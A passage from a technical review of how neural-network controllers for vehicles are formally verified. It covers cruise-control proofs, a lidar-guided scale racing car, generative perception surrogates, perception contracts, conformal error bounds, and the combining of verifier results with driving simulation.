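Suppose B = 8 metres per second squared, T = 0.1 seconds and w = 20 metres per second. The car then needs 25 metres to stop under full braking. With a gap of 40 metres, the network is allowed to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. With a gap of 26.5 metres, it is not allowed to hold the car's speed constant, because after 0.1 seconds the car would have 24.5 metres left and need 25 to stop. Braking at 2 metres per second squared is just enough.

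Teuber and colleagues proved the general argument in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. An open-loop verifier then only has to check that the network chooses a permitted acceleration for every gap and closing speed that satisfy the invariant. Ordinary verifiers accept only linear conditions, but the condition for a permitted acceleration contains squares. Their tool, N3V, therefore encloses the curves between straight lines, passes the resulting linear problems to a verifier, and tests any counterexamples against the original condition.

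A network with four layers of 64 neurons chose unsafe accelerations for about 3% of inputs. The team retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the unsafe regions. N3V then took about two minutes to prove the retrained network safe, except at gaps below 0.08 metres, where a backup controller would have to brake. For comparison, the team ran several reachability tools on 0.009% of the states. The best of them took 711 seconds to prove safety over a tenth of a second.

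The example is still far from a real car. The proof sets B to 100. In metres per second squared, that is about ten times the acceleration of gravity and far more than tyres can deliver. The largest network the team has verified this way is for an aircraft and has 270 ReLUs. Someone also has to find the invariant, which is easy for one car following another but much harder for a busy junction.

### A specification and its simulator

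*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* applies the method to a single highway lane in which the other car may accelerate and brake as it likes, within fixed limits. To be safe behind it, the controlled car must be able to stop in time even if the other car brakes as hard as it can:

xₑ + vₑ²/(2b) + L < xₒ + vₒ²/(2B).

Here xₑ and vₑ are the position and speed of the controlled car, xₒ and vₒ are those of the car ahead, and L is the length of a car. The weakest braking the controlled car can rely on is b, and the strongest the other car can use is B. If both drive at 30 metres per second, with b = 5 and B = 8, the controlled car must be about 34 metres plus a car length behind the other, before any allowance for reaction time.

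The verifier found 14,917 regions where the first network made unsafe decisions. Simulations started from those regions produced 538 crashes, and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. The team then trained a smaller network on more sudden stops. It completed 1,000 simulated drives behind a braking car without a crash, but the verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car, from dangerous starting states that the 1,000 drives had missed.

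The study also compared the written specification of the highway task with the simulator supplied for it, and found several mismatches:

- In the specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default setting, it lowers a target speed by 5. A car driving at 10 with a target of 20 therefore gets a new target of 15 and speeds up.
- The specification allows for weak brakes, but the simulator always provides full braking power.
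- The simulated traffic rarely brakes hard.
- The simulator seems to start drives from only a small part of the permitted states.
- The simulator calculates motion in time steps that are too coarse. In 181 cases with ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking car, the controlled car crashed even though it braked fully from the start, which the proof rules out. In finer steps, these crashes disappeared.

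The last mismatch is easy to reproduce. If a simulator moves a car at its old speed for each tenth-of-a-second step and then reduces the speed, a car braking from 20 metres per second stops one metre too far forward. A slower car ahead overshoots by less, so the simulated gap between them ends up too small.

The team changed the simulator's settings to match the specification, then verified networks trained in the adjusted simulator. They acknowledge that in other projects the model might be wrong and the simulator right. They did not compare either one with a real car.

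### A verified racing car in a real hallway

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) made such a comparison with a one-tenth-scale car. A network steered it through a hallway with right-angled turns at up to 2.4 metres per second. Ten times a second, the network received a lidar scan, a list of distances to the nearest obstacle in different directions. The full scan has 1,081 rays, but most of their networks used only 21.

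The proof could include the sensor because the hallway has simple geometry. If a wall is *d* metres away and a ray leaves the car at an angle φ from the shortest line to the wall, the ray should measure d/cos φ. When a ray is almost parallel to the wall, a small uncertainty in the car's heading becomes a large uncertainty in the network's input. With the wall 0.75 metres away, for example, a ray at 80 degrees measures 4.3 metres and one at 81 degrees measures 4.8. Near a corner, a ray may also hit either of two walls, so the program has to follow both possibilities.

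From any starting point in a 20-centimetre range across the hallway, the car had to drive for seven seconds and round one turn without coming within 0.3 metres of a wall. The tool, Verisig, split the range into pieces of 0.5 centimetres, or smaller ones if the proof failed. It verified ten of the twelve networks with 21 rays, averaging about one to six hours per piece. In many cases, analysing the network took only around a tenth of that time, and analysing the car's motion and the lidar model took the rest. With 41 rays, Verisig ran out of time on two of 100 pieces for the smaller network and could not verify the larger one. With 61 rays, it verified neither network.

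The team then drove each of the twelve networks ten times in a real hallway with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with the hallway unchanged. Grouping the networks by how hard they were to verify gives these results:

| Networks | Runs without hitting a wall, surfaces covered | Runs without hitting a wall, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, proved with 0.5 cm pieces | 64 of 70 (91%) | 52 of 70 (74%) |
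| Three, proved only with 0.2 cm pieces | 26 of 30 (87%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Two, not proved | 19 of 20 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

Under the conditions closest to the model, networks with a safety proof did no better than those without one. In the unchanged hallway, the networks that were easiest to verify drove best. This makes sense, since a network that has to be verified in small pieces is sensitive to small changes in its input. But six of those seven networks were trained with the same algorithm, which may be the real reason they drove best.

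The lidar caused the crashes. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the sensor reports open space where there is a wall. The lidar model was otherwise good, with over 90% of undeflected rays coming within 5 centimetres of the predicted distance. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five random rays near the turn in simulation, the verified networks began to crash there too. The proofs were correct under the assumption that every ray returns, but this assumption did not hold in the real hallway.

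*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) added the missing rays to the model. It used the real scans to train a classifier that predicts which rays will disappear at each position, and verified the car together with a second network that repairs damaged scans. The proof depends on how well the classifier predicts the missing rays. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), a racing-car study, instead uses recorded drives to estimate how large the perception error can be in each part of the track, so its guarantee is statistical.

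### What the proofs assume

Each of these proofs relies on assumptions about the vehicle, the other road users and the sensors:

| Proof | Vehicle | Other road users | Sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH cruise control | Follows the equations exactly on a straight, level road | One lead car with a fixed braking command | Exact distance and speeds |
| Cruise control without a time limit | Full braking always available | One car ahead at constant speed | Exact gap and closing speed |
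| Highway lane | At least the guaranteed braking, and a decision at least every T seconds | One car in the same lane, with limited speed and acceleration | Exact positions and speeds |
| Racing car | No sideways slip, constant throttle | None | Every lidar ray measures the true distance to a wall |

Engineers can replace an exact value with a range, as the highway proof does for braking power, but the car then has to leave more room. In the earlier example, with a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the car needed 25 metres under full braking. If a wet road halves the available braking, it needs 50 metres. On a dry road, a one-metre error in the measured gap adds one metre to the required distance, and an error of half a metre per second in the closing speed adds about 1.3 metres.

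A wider range can't cover every event. If a driver from the next lane cuts in 15 metres ahead at the same closing speed, the invariant is already false, and even full braking can't prevent a collision unless the other driver speeds up or moves away. A proof for a single lane doesn't apply here. To cover this case, engineers would have to model the next lane and assume a limit on how closely other drivers cut in, which real drivers may not respect.

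## How can a camera be included in a proof?

For the racing car, a simple formula predicted each lidar reading from the car's position and the shape of the hallway. No such formula exists for a camera on a road, because the pixel values depend on the car's position and heading but also on the colour of the car ahead, the height of the sun, wet patches on the asphalt and everything else in view. Defining every image the camera could take from one position is therefore about as hard as defining every image that contains a pedestrian, the problem that Seshia and colleagues raised.

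Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one step of the closed loop, in slightly simplified form, as

x′ = D(x, C(P(x, e))),

where x is the vehicle's state, e everything else that affects the image, P the camera, C the network that turns the image into a command, and D the equations of motion. Reachability analysis can handle C and D but has nothing to compute with for P. Engineers can sometimes calculate P from the geometry of a very simple scene, but not for an ordinary street. Researchers instead replace the camera with a network that a verifier can analyse, work out how much perception error the vehicle can tolerate, or estimate the error from recorded drives.

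### A generator in place of the camera

A perception surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for the camera and the scene. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a neural network to serve as one for a small aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. (Sydney Katz, the lead author, is not the Katz of Reluplex.) A camera on the right wing films the runway, and software shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. From this picture, a network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. The steering angle in degrees is then

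φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂,

where the hats mark estimates. An aircraft one metre off centre and pointing straight ahead therefore steers 0.74 degrees back towards the centre line, if the estimates are right.

The team used 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, each labelled with its true p and θ, to train a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). Its generator computes a picture from p and θ, and its discriminator learns to distinguish generated pictures from recorded ones, which gives the generator an error to reduce. The generator also takes two numbers, called latent variables, that account for differences between pictures taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Because most verifiers couldn't handle this generator, the team trained a simpler ReLU network to imitate it.

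The generator's output is the perception network's input, so the two together form one network with four inputs instead of 128. The team divided the possible states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated picture could cause, and the equations of motion then gave the cells the aircraft could reach next. From any start on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the reachable cells shrink within 16 seconds to a small region around the centre line. A separate calculation proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting cells. The exceptions are cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards and probably has too little time to turn.

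Rounding up to whole cells at every step makes the computed region larger than necessary. Cai and colleagues analysed the network and the motion together, and joined two control periods into one larger network to round less often. The final region shrank from 661 cells to 240.

### Braking for an obstacle

Cai and colleagues also applied the method to a car approaching a stationary vehicle. The network receives an image of 32 by 32 pixels and sets the brakes 20 times a second. The team divided the combinations of distance, up to 60 metres, and speed, up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. Simulations starting from 3,463 of these cells ended in collisions.

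When the team analysed one control period at a time, they could not prove a single cell safe, not even for a car 60 metres away and almost at rest. This was because the grid was too coarse. At 0.3 metres per second, the car moves 1.5 centimetres between decisions, but a cell is 60 centimetres long, and the program counts a whole cell as reachable if the computed set crosses into any part of it. The set therefore advances a full cell at every step until it reaches the obstacle. When the team joined three periods into one network, they proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided. A slower controller was easier to verify. With five decisions a second instead of 20, simulation found 4.4% more unsafe cells, but only 3.5% of all cells remained undecided, because the car moved further each time before the set was rounded up to whole cells.

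In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett used the same generator to settle every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a collision from each of the other 3,464. They obtained more than half of the proofs by working backwards from the collision. The full computation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

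Many of these proofs require little of the network. In the benchmark's equations, the car slows down by 2.53 metres per second squared even without braking, and by 7.93 with full braking. From 10 metres per second, it stops within about 20 metres if the network never brakes, and no network could stop it within 6 metres. By this calculation, roughly 3,800 cells are safe whatever the camera shows, and a collision is unavoidable in more than 3,000. The network's response to the images affects the outcome only in the remaining 3,000 or so.

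### World models with and without lighting

A cGAN's latent variables usually have no physical meaning. The braking proofs let each of four latent variables vary between −0.01 and 0.01, but nobody can say what range of weather or lighting this represents. Akinwande and colleagues therefore trained a different kind of surrogate for a colour version of the braking problem. Its single latent variable is the sun's angle above the horizon, from 0 to 90 degrees. They call this surrogate a world model, although it only computes an image from the state, while separate equations compute the motion.

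A proof with this surrogate covers a range of conditions that an engineer can understand. It covers more than necessary, since it allows the sun to jump from the horizon to the zenith between two frames, but it does not cover rain or a dirty lens. So far, the team has proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions from 3,498. The other 1,825 are open, nearly all because the team has not analysed them yet.

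The world model has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the earlier colour generator, yet its images are closer to those of the driving simulator CARLA. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, it scores 0.82 and the earlier generator scores 0.49. The comparison favours the world model somewhat because its training images came from the same set of simulated drives as the test images and it was given the correct height of the sun.

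The perception network is now the harder part to verify. In about 10 hours of computing, the team proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional network whose distance estimates were off by 0.38 metres on average. A much larger network based on attention, the mechanism used in transformers, had an average error of 0.17 metres, but the team proved only 10 cells safe in the same time. A developer might therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

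In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (first posted December 2025), Geng, Li and colleagues left out latent variables, so their world model produces exactly one image for each state. During training, they covered small patches of each recorded image to find which pixels affected the controller's output, and gave errors in those pixels more weight. They also penalised the model when the controller gave different commands for the generated and recorded images.

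On a CARLA braking task, the average difference between those commands was 0.025 for the world model and 0.123 for a cGAN, on a scale from 0 to 1. The computed bounds on the safety margin were also just over a quarter as wide. But simulated drives with the world model deviated from drives with the original images by 4.5% of the range of states, only slightly less than the 5.3% for the cGAN. The bounds were narrower partly because a proof with one image per state is easier, as it doesn't cover changes in lighting. Even so, Geng and colleagues could not settle 56% of the starting set within 800 seconds when they also let the braking strength vary.

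### An image the generator cannot make

The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but no others. If the real camera records a skid mark that appears in none of the generator's images, the proof does not limit the network's response. Strictly speaking, the proof applies to hardly any real image, because a generator almost never reproduces a photograph pixel for pixel.

The guarantee can still hold if the network responds to the real image with a command within the range computed for that state. A skid mark that changes the steering by a tenth of a degree may be harmless, but mistaking a shadow for the centre line may not be. After an unexpected image, the guarantee applies again when the next ordinary image arrives, provided the vehicle is still in a state from which the proof guarantees safety.

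Katz and colleagues measured the gap by finding the generated picture closest to each recorded one, using the Euclidean distance between pixel values. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1, as does changing all 128 pixels by about 23 of 255 shades each. The measurement exposed a faulty generator that could draw only the stretches of runway between the centre-line dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out every picture that shows a dash.

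The team suggests combining the generator with pixel noise. If every real picture lay within some distance of a generated one, a proof covering every picture within that distance would cover the real ones. But the proof would have to cover a much larger input set, and recorded pictures give only an estimate of the required distance. The recordings came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, so a small distance between them and the generated pictures is no evidence that the distance would be small for other runways or other weather.

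### Perception contracts

A perception contract avoids modelling images. Engineers first work out how accurate the perception network must be for the vehicle to stay safe, then test whether it is that accurate. Hsieh, Astorga, Mitra and colleagues developed this approach. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a contract as a bound on perception error that is sufficient to prove the closed loop safe.

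Take the car that corrects its lateral position twice a second. If it is y metres left of the centre of its lane, it should move sideways at a speed of −y. Now it has to rely on a camera network's estimate, ŷ = y + e, where e is the error. Gusts of wind also move it by up to 0.1 metres between corrections. After half a second, its offset is

y′ = y − 0.5ŷ + w = 0.5y − 0.5e + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

The Tesla in the simulations by Ghalan and colleagues had 0.668 metres of room on each side. If the car is anywhere in its lane and |e| ≤ ε, its next offset is at most 0.334 + 0.5ε + 0.1. This stays within 0.668 as long as

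ε ≤ 0.468 metres.

Under this contract, the car stays in its lane for a journey of any length as long as the network's error never exceeds 47 centimetres. The proof does not model pixels, so it still holds if the network or camera is replaced, provided the error stays within the same bound.

A single error bound for all positions is stricter than necessary. In the centre of the lane, the car can tolerate an error of up to 1.14 metres in either direction. At the left edge, it can tolerate an estimate up to 1.80 metres too far left, but only 0.47 metres too far right. An error to the left only makes the car steer back harder. More networks can therefore satisfy a contract whose bound depends on position, though such a contract is more complicated to derive and check.

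To check the contract, a developer runs the network on images with known positions and counts the violations, which gives an estimate rather than a proof. As in other offline tests, the images should include views from an off-centre car, where the contract is strictest. If a perception surrogate is available, a verifier can instead prove the error bound for every generated image. This component-level proof no longer has to follow the car step by step, but it covers only the images that the generator can make.

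### From one image to a whole drive

Suppose the network meets the contract on 99% of test images. At two decisions per second, a 25-second drive involves 50 decisions. If the errors were independent, the chance of meeting the contract every time would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

Errors on consecutive images are rarely independent, but the union bound doesn't require them to be. It states that the chance of at least one violation is no greater than the sum of the chances at each step:

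P(at least one violation) ≤ 50 × 1% = 50%.

The drive therefore has at least a 50% chance of being free of violations. If the violations all occur on the same few drives, the true figure could be as high as 99%. Guaranteeing 95% by this method would require a violation rate of at most 0.1% at each decision.

These figures are upper limits on the probability that the proof's assumption is violated. That probability can be much higher than the probability that the car leaves its lane, because the car may be in the centre of its lane when the violation occurs, or the error may push it towards the centre.

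### Error bounds from recorded drives

Conformal prediction works in the opposite direction. Instead of fixing the tolerable error and counting violations, the developer fixes the probability and calculates an error bound from data. The calculation can treat a whole drive as one data point. For each of N recorded drives, the developer notes the largest perception error, then sorts these N numbers. The bound that a new drive will respect with probability 1 − α is the number in position

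⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 drives and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest. If the new drive comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th.

Bounding the error over whole drives allows the errors within a drive to depend on each other in any way, and it requires less data. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 drives, whereas bounding the error at each of 50 steps separately and adding up the failure probabilities would take at least 999. But a failure probability of one in a million would still require about a million drives.

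A single error bound for the whole drive can be looser than necessary in most places because the largest errors often occur in the same few. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, from December 2025, divides the state space into regions and calculates a bound for each. On a track with two straights and a corner, for example, the developer could allow a 1% chance of exceeding the bound on each straight and 3% in the corner. By the union bound, the chance of exceeding any of them is at most 5%. Reachability analysis then computes the set of states the vehicle could reach, using the error bound for whichever region it is in. The vehicle stays in this set whenever the errors stay within their bounds, which happens on at least 95% of drives.

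The team tested the method on an image-based version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. They blurred the images, which made the position estimates much worse in some places than in others. With seven regions, the computed sets were 21% smaller than with the best time-varying bounds. In 2,000 new simulated drives, the errors stayed within the bounds 95.2% of the time. The analysis took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the time-based method.

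The benefit was much smaller for a simulated racing car with lidar. Most of the divisions the team tried let them prove that the car stays 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20 for the time-based method. A 95% guarantee would also be far too weak for a road vehicle, even if only a few of the remaining drives ended in a crash.

The guarantee also requires new drives to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A retrained controller takes the vehicle to different places, so developers need new recordings after retraining. They also need new recordings if the vehicle moves to a darker city.

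### Checking the model in a new environment

Peper and colleagues offer a way to check whether a probabilistic model of perception still fits when the environment changes. They divide the states into tiles and record how often each size of error occurs in each tile. Because the data are limited, they calculate a range for each probability instead of a single value. A program called a model checker then finds the least safe combination of probabilities within these ranges. This gives a lower limit on the chance that the vehicle completes its task safely.

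In a simplified example with one tile and one kind of error, the network misjudges the position in 20 of 200 images from the original environment. The 95% range for the true error rate is 6.2% to 15.0%, and the safety calculation allows for any rate in that range. In a new town, the network misjudges 24 of 200 images. If every error rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is an 87% probability that the true rate in the town lies in the old range. In fog, the network misjudges 60 of 200 images and that probability is practically zero, so the old safety calculation no longer applies, although the vehicle may still be safe.

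The team tested the check on a simulated agent walking to a target with noisy estimates of the target's position. The calculated probability of a fit was between 65% and 78% in four data sets from the original environment, and zero in ten environments with shifted estimates. The separation is clear, but even the smallest of these shifts had cut the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50%. The team left out smaller shifts because they couldn't be certain whether those environments still matched the model, so the experiment doesn't show how the check handles borderline cases.

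The theorem is meant for the most cautious version of the method, which uses the tile with the worst fit. The experiments instead used the median of all tiles, because tiles with little data gave unreliable results. But a median can look good even when almost half of the tiles fit badly, and those tiles could include the few metres before a pedestrian crossing. Wider probability ranges would let more environments pass the check but would weaken the safety guarantee.

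### Comparing the guarantees

| Approach | Proved | Estimated from data | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception surrogate | The vehicle is safe for every image the generator can produce | How closely generated images, or the resulting commands, match recorded ones | Real images lead to no command outside the computed range |
| Perception contract | The vehicle is safe as long as the perception error stays within the bound | How often the network meets the bound | The test images represent those on the road |
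| Conformal error bounds | The vehicle stays in the computed set as long as the errors stay within their bounds | The error bounds for a chosen share of drives | New drives come from the same distribution as the recorded ones |

All three also assume that the equations of motion are right. The choice between them depends partly on the driving stack. Contracts and conformal bounds usually compare an estimate, such as the lateral position, with its true value, but an end-to-end network that turns pixels directly into steering produces no such estimate. Developers can still join it to a generator, as Geng and colleagues did with their braking network. They could also write the contract for the steering command, as the range of angles that is safe in each state, much as Teuber and colleagues did for acceleration. They would then test how often the network's steering falls within that range on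 images taken from known positions.

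## How are network proofs and vehicle simulation combined?

A verifier can check a network on every image in a set, and a simulator can run the whole driving stack. Researchers therefore combine the two by using the result of one to direct or interpret the other. That result may be a range of driving situations, a list of images the network gets wrong, a limit on steering errors, or an assumption the car must check while it drives.

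### Where perception errors matter

Many perception errors are harmless, so it helps to find the dangerous situations before examining the network. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, do this by simulating the vehicle with two imaginary networks. One classifies every image correctly, and the other gets every image wrong. Neither needs any actual images, so the simulator only has to vary a few numbers, such as the car's initial speed and its distance from an obstacle. The method, compositional falsification, has four steps:

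1. Simulate the vehicle with perfect perception and record the starting conditions from which it meets the requirement.
2. Do the same with perception that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starting conditions that are safe with perfect perception but unsafe with wrong perception. These form the region of uncertainty.
4. Look for images from this region that the real network misclassifies, and simulate the vehicle with the real network in those situations.

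If the errors turn out to be harmless, the program updates the region and searches again.

Suppose a car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, its radar detects obstacles within 30 metres, and its camera can detect them further away. At 14 metres per second, the car needs 24.5 metres to stop, so the radar alone is enough. At 17 metres per second, it needs about 36 metres. If the obstacle is 35 metres away, the car hits it even with a perfect camera, and the engineers have to improve the brakes or lower the speed. If the obstacle is 50 metres away, the car stops in time only if the camera detects it from more than about 36 metres away, so this is the only case in the region of uncertainty.

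Dreossi and colleagues applied the method to a more detailed emergency braking model, also with a radar range of 30 metres. The car drives at up to 40 miles per hour (64 km/h) towards a stationary car up to 60 metres away. An image has 1.8 million colour values, far too many to search, so the team generated pictures of a car on a desert road and varied only the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They sampled 1,000 evenly spread combinations. The image classifier AlexNet tended to miss the car when it was in the middle of the road rather than in a lane.

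The team then simulated the braking system with some of the misclassified pictures. The score is the smallest distance to the other car, so a negative score means a collision:

| Initial speed and distance | Picture | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | Missed, car in the middle of the road | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Missed, car in the middle of the road | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Recognised, car on the right | 9.09 |
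| 31 mph, 56 m | Missed, car in the middle of the road | −24.38 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Recognised, car on the left | 12.41 |
| 28 mph, 50 m | Missed | 9.93 |
| 24 mph, 35 m | Missed | 7.40 |

In the last two cases, the network missed the car but the braking system still stopped in time. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away. That error had no effect because the braking system uses only radar at such distances.

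These tests prove nothing about the pictures and speeds that the team did not try. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same decomposition could support a proof if a verifier replaced the simulations and covered the whole region. Someone would also have to show that always-wrong perception is the worst case. This is plausible for emergency braking, where missing an obstacle for longer only delays the brakes. But a planner can also fail because perception's output keeps changing, as Apollo's planner did when it switched between yielding to a pedestrian and going ahead. A network that is wrong half the time could then cause a crash that would not happen with a network that is always right or always wrong.

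### From the network's mistakes to a simulated drive

The search can also begin with the network. Dreossi and colleagues trained a classifier for the braking system that had to detect cows, using 1,000 road images, and it reached 95% accuracy on validation images. They then varied the cow's sideways position by up to 4 metres, its rotation and the redness of the image. This uncovered a cluster of errors and one isolated error among correct answers. When they ran simulations with the misclassified images, most ended with the car hitting the cow, which a developer could not have learned from the 5% error rate alone.

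Simulations can start from a verifier's counterexamples in the same way, as they did in the highway study with KeYmaera X. Testing the network on images takes much less computation than simulating drives, but the images may show situations that the car never gets into, and a mistake on one image may not matter if the network gets the next one right.

Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, search the closed loop directly. They vary the scenario, such as the colours of the other cars, instead of the image, and score the resulting drive. They choose the initial tests with covering arrays, which include every combination of values for any two parameters (or any three or four). Four parameters with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests include every pair of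 values. A search then looks for drives with a score close to zero, in which the car only just hits something. These crashes are the most useful to engineers because a small improvement might have prevented them, whereas no driving stack can avoid a car that swerves into it at the last moment. The method never analyses the network separately, so every test requires a full simulation.

### A steering limit for every strength of fog

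Ghalan and colleagues (September 2026) derive a steering tolerance of 0.84 degrees from the lane width and the car's speed, then use it as the property that a verifier has to prove about the network. Their study is the most direct public comparison of network proofs with closed-loop driving for an end-to-end steering network.

The team first needed a set of foggy images that a verifier could handle. They placed the simulated camera at one position on the road and rendered the view twice, in clear weather and in fog. They then blended the two:

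**x**(s) = **x**_clear + s(**x**_fog − **x**_clear), with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1.

The variable s sets the amount of fog in the image, from none at s = 0 to the full fog at s = 1. Changing s changes thousands of pixels, but s is the only unknown. Night and a low sun were modelled the same way.

The standard fog formula was tried and rejected because the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's own fog, even though the images looked similar. Paired real photographs in good and bad weather were also rejected, because each pair came from two separate drives and differed in more than the weather. Rain was unsuitable because the simulator draws it at random.

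The team trained two networks for a highway and two for an arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one network only on clear images and the other on images from all four conditions. To keep the networks small enough to verify, the team trained them to imitate a larger one similar to PilotNet. The smaller networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs.

On the arterial road, the verifier examined 133 camera positions about 14 metres apart. At each position, CROWN computed how far any strength of the disturbance could move the steering from the network's own output for the clear image. The range of s was cut into 16 pieces, since four pieces had been too coarse in one case. The network gets a certificate if

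max |(1/133) Σ Δₚ(sₚ)| ≤ δ_tol,

where Δₚ(sₚ) is the steering deviation at position *p* and δ_tol the tolerance. Each position may have a different strength sₚ. Ten strengths at each position would give 10¹³³ combinations, which no test programme could drive. The verifier doesn't have to go through them either. The largest possible average is simply the average of the 133 largest deviations, so it can treat each position separately. This took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as simulating the drives for one case.

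### Sixteen cases, driven and verified

Four networks and four conditions make 16 cases, and the team drove three laps in each. The verifier certified nine cases and refused seven. Four of the nine certificates are uninformative because they concern clear weather. These are the other 12 cases:

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear images only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
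| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, clear images only | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
| Arterial, all conditions | Stayed in lane, refused | Stayed in lane, refused | Stayed in lane, certified |

No car with a certificate left its lane, which is encouraging. But only five of the certificates are informative, and even five independent successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. In low sun on the arterial road, one of the five cars strayed 2.19 feet (0.67 metres) from the centre, as far as it could go without leaving its lane. The certificate limits only the extra steering error caused by the low sun, and with this network the car already strayed by up to 0.40 metres in clear weather.

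The strongest argument for verifying every strength comes from the network trained on clear images and driven on the arterial road. These are its average steering deviations as a share of the tolerance:

| Condition | At full strength | At the worst single strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01 (s = 0.41) |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 (s = 0.60) |

A bound computed only at full strength would have certified both cases, although the car left its lane on every lap. Verifying every strength therefore prevented two false certificates. This doesn't explain why the laps failed, because they were driven at full strength, and nobody has yet driven the car at lower strengths. The deviation for fog is only 1% above the tolerance. Since the tolerance depends on the square of the assumed reaction time, reducing that time from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds would bring the deviation within it.

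The verifier rejected the two cases in which the car drove cleanly, fog and night with the network trained on all conditions, only because the property allows the condition's strength to vary from position to position. There is reason to keep such patterns in the property, even though no ordinary fog produces them. The verifier rejected the clear-trained network in low sun on the highway solely because of them, and that car left its lane. The rejection in fog may also have been a useful warning. The team trained 16 more networks on all conditions for the arterial road and put them through a stricter driving test. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it.

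### Blends, averages and a fitted constant

An equal blend of a clear image and a foggy one differs from an image of fog at half the density. If full fog leaves 4% of the contrast of a distant lane marking, then by the usual fog formula, fog of half the density would leave 20%, the square root of 0.04. The blend leaves 52%. The mismatch is more obvious when day and night images are blended, because sunlight and headlight beams appear in the same picture. The certificate covers all these blends but may not cover real weather of intermediate strength.

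Proof and driving agree in all six highway cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the team fitted the reaction time to the highway laps, although a fairly wide range of reaction times would have given the same verdicts. On the arterial road, where the team reused the fitted value unchanged, proof and driving agree in four of the six cases.

The images come from fixed positions along captured routes, so the proofs do not cover the 14 metres of road between one position and the next, or the view from a car that has drifted away from those positions.

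Averaging is the most serious weakness. If the steering deviation were five times the tolerance at 10 of the 133 positions and zero at the others, the average would be only 38% of the tolerance and the network would still be certified. Yet the car could leave its lane within 0.83 seconds of reaching that stretch. The team proved a bound on an average over separate images, so the claim that the car stays in its lane still depends on the simulated laps.

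### Checking a proof's assumptions while driving

Engineers can also make a proof conditional on an assumption and have the car check that assumption as it drives. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* for a network developed by Audi. The network computes the next point the car should steer for and the direction it should face there. The researchers wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

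Nobody can define "the road bends to the right" in terms of pixels. One method therefore uses a small classifier, trained to recognise right-hand bends from the values of neurons in one of the network's last layers. The verifier analyses only the few layers after that one, looking for neuron values that the classifier labels as a right-hand bend but that make the network steer far to the left.

The team recorded the neuron values produced by training images from a stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, and assumed that the values would stay within the same limits on the road. Without limits, the verifier would find counterexamples that no road image could produce. If a neuron's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 in training, the monitor raises a warning when the value reaches 0.7, because the proof no longer applies.

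Separate limits for each neuron were often too loose. Suppose two neurons both range from 0 to 1, and the output is their difference. With separate limits, the output could be anything from −1 to 1. If the two values never differed by more than 0.2 in training, adding a limit on the difference makes it possible to prove that the output stays between −0.2 and 0.2. The monitor then has to check the difference as well.

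The team proved the property about steering far to the left, provided the monitor raises no warning. They could not prove that the network never outputs a straight course in a right-hand bend, and they suspect a fault in the network itself. They report no vehicle simulation, so the effect on driving is unknown.

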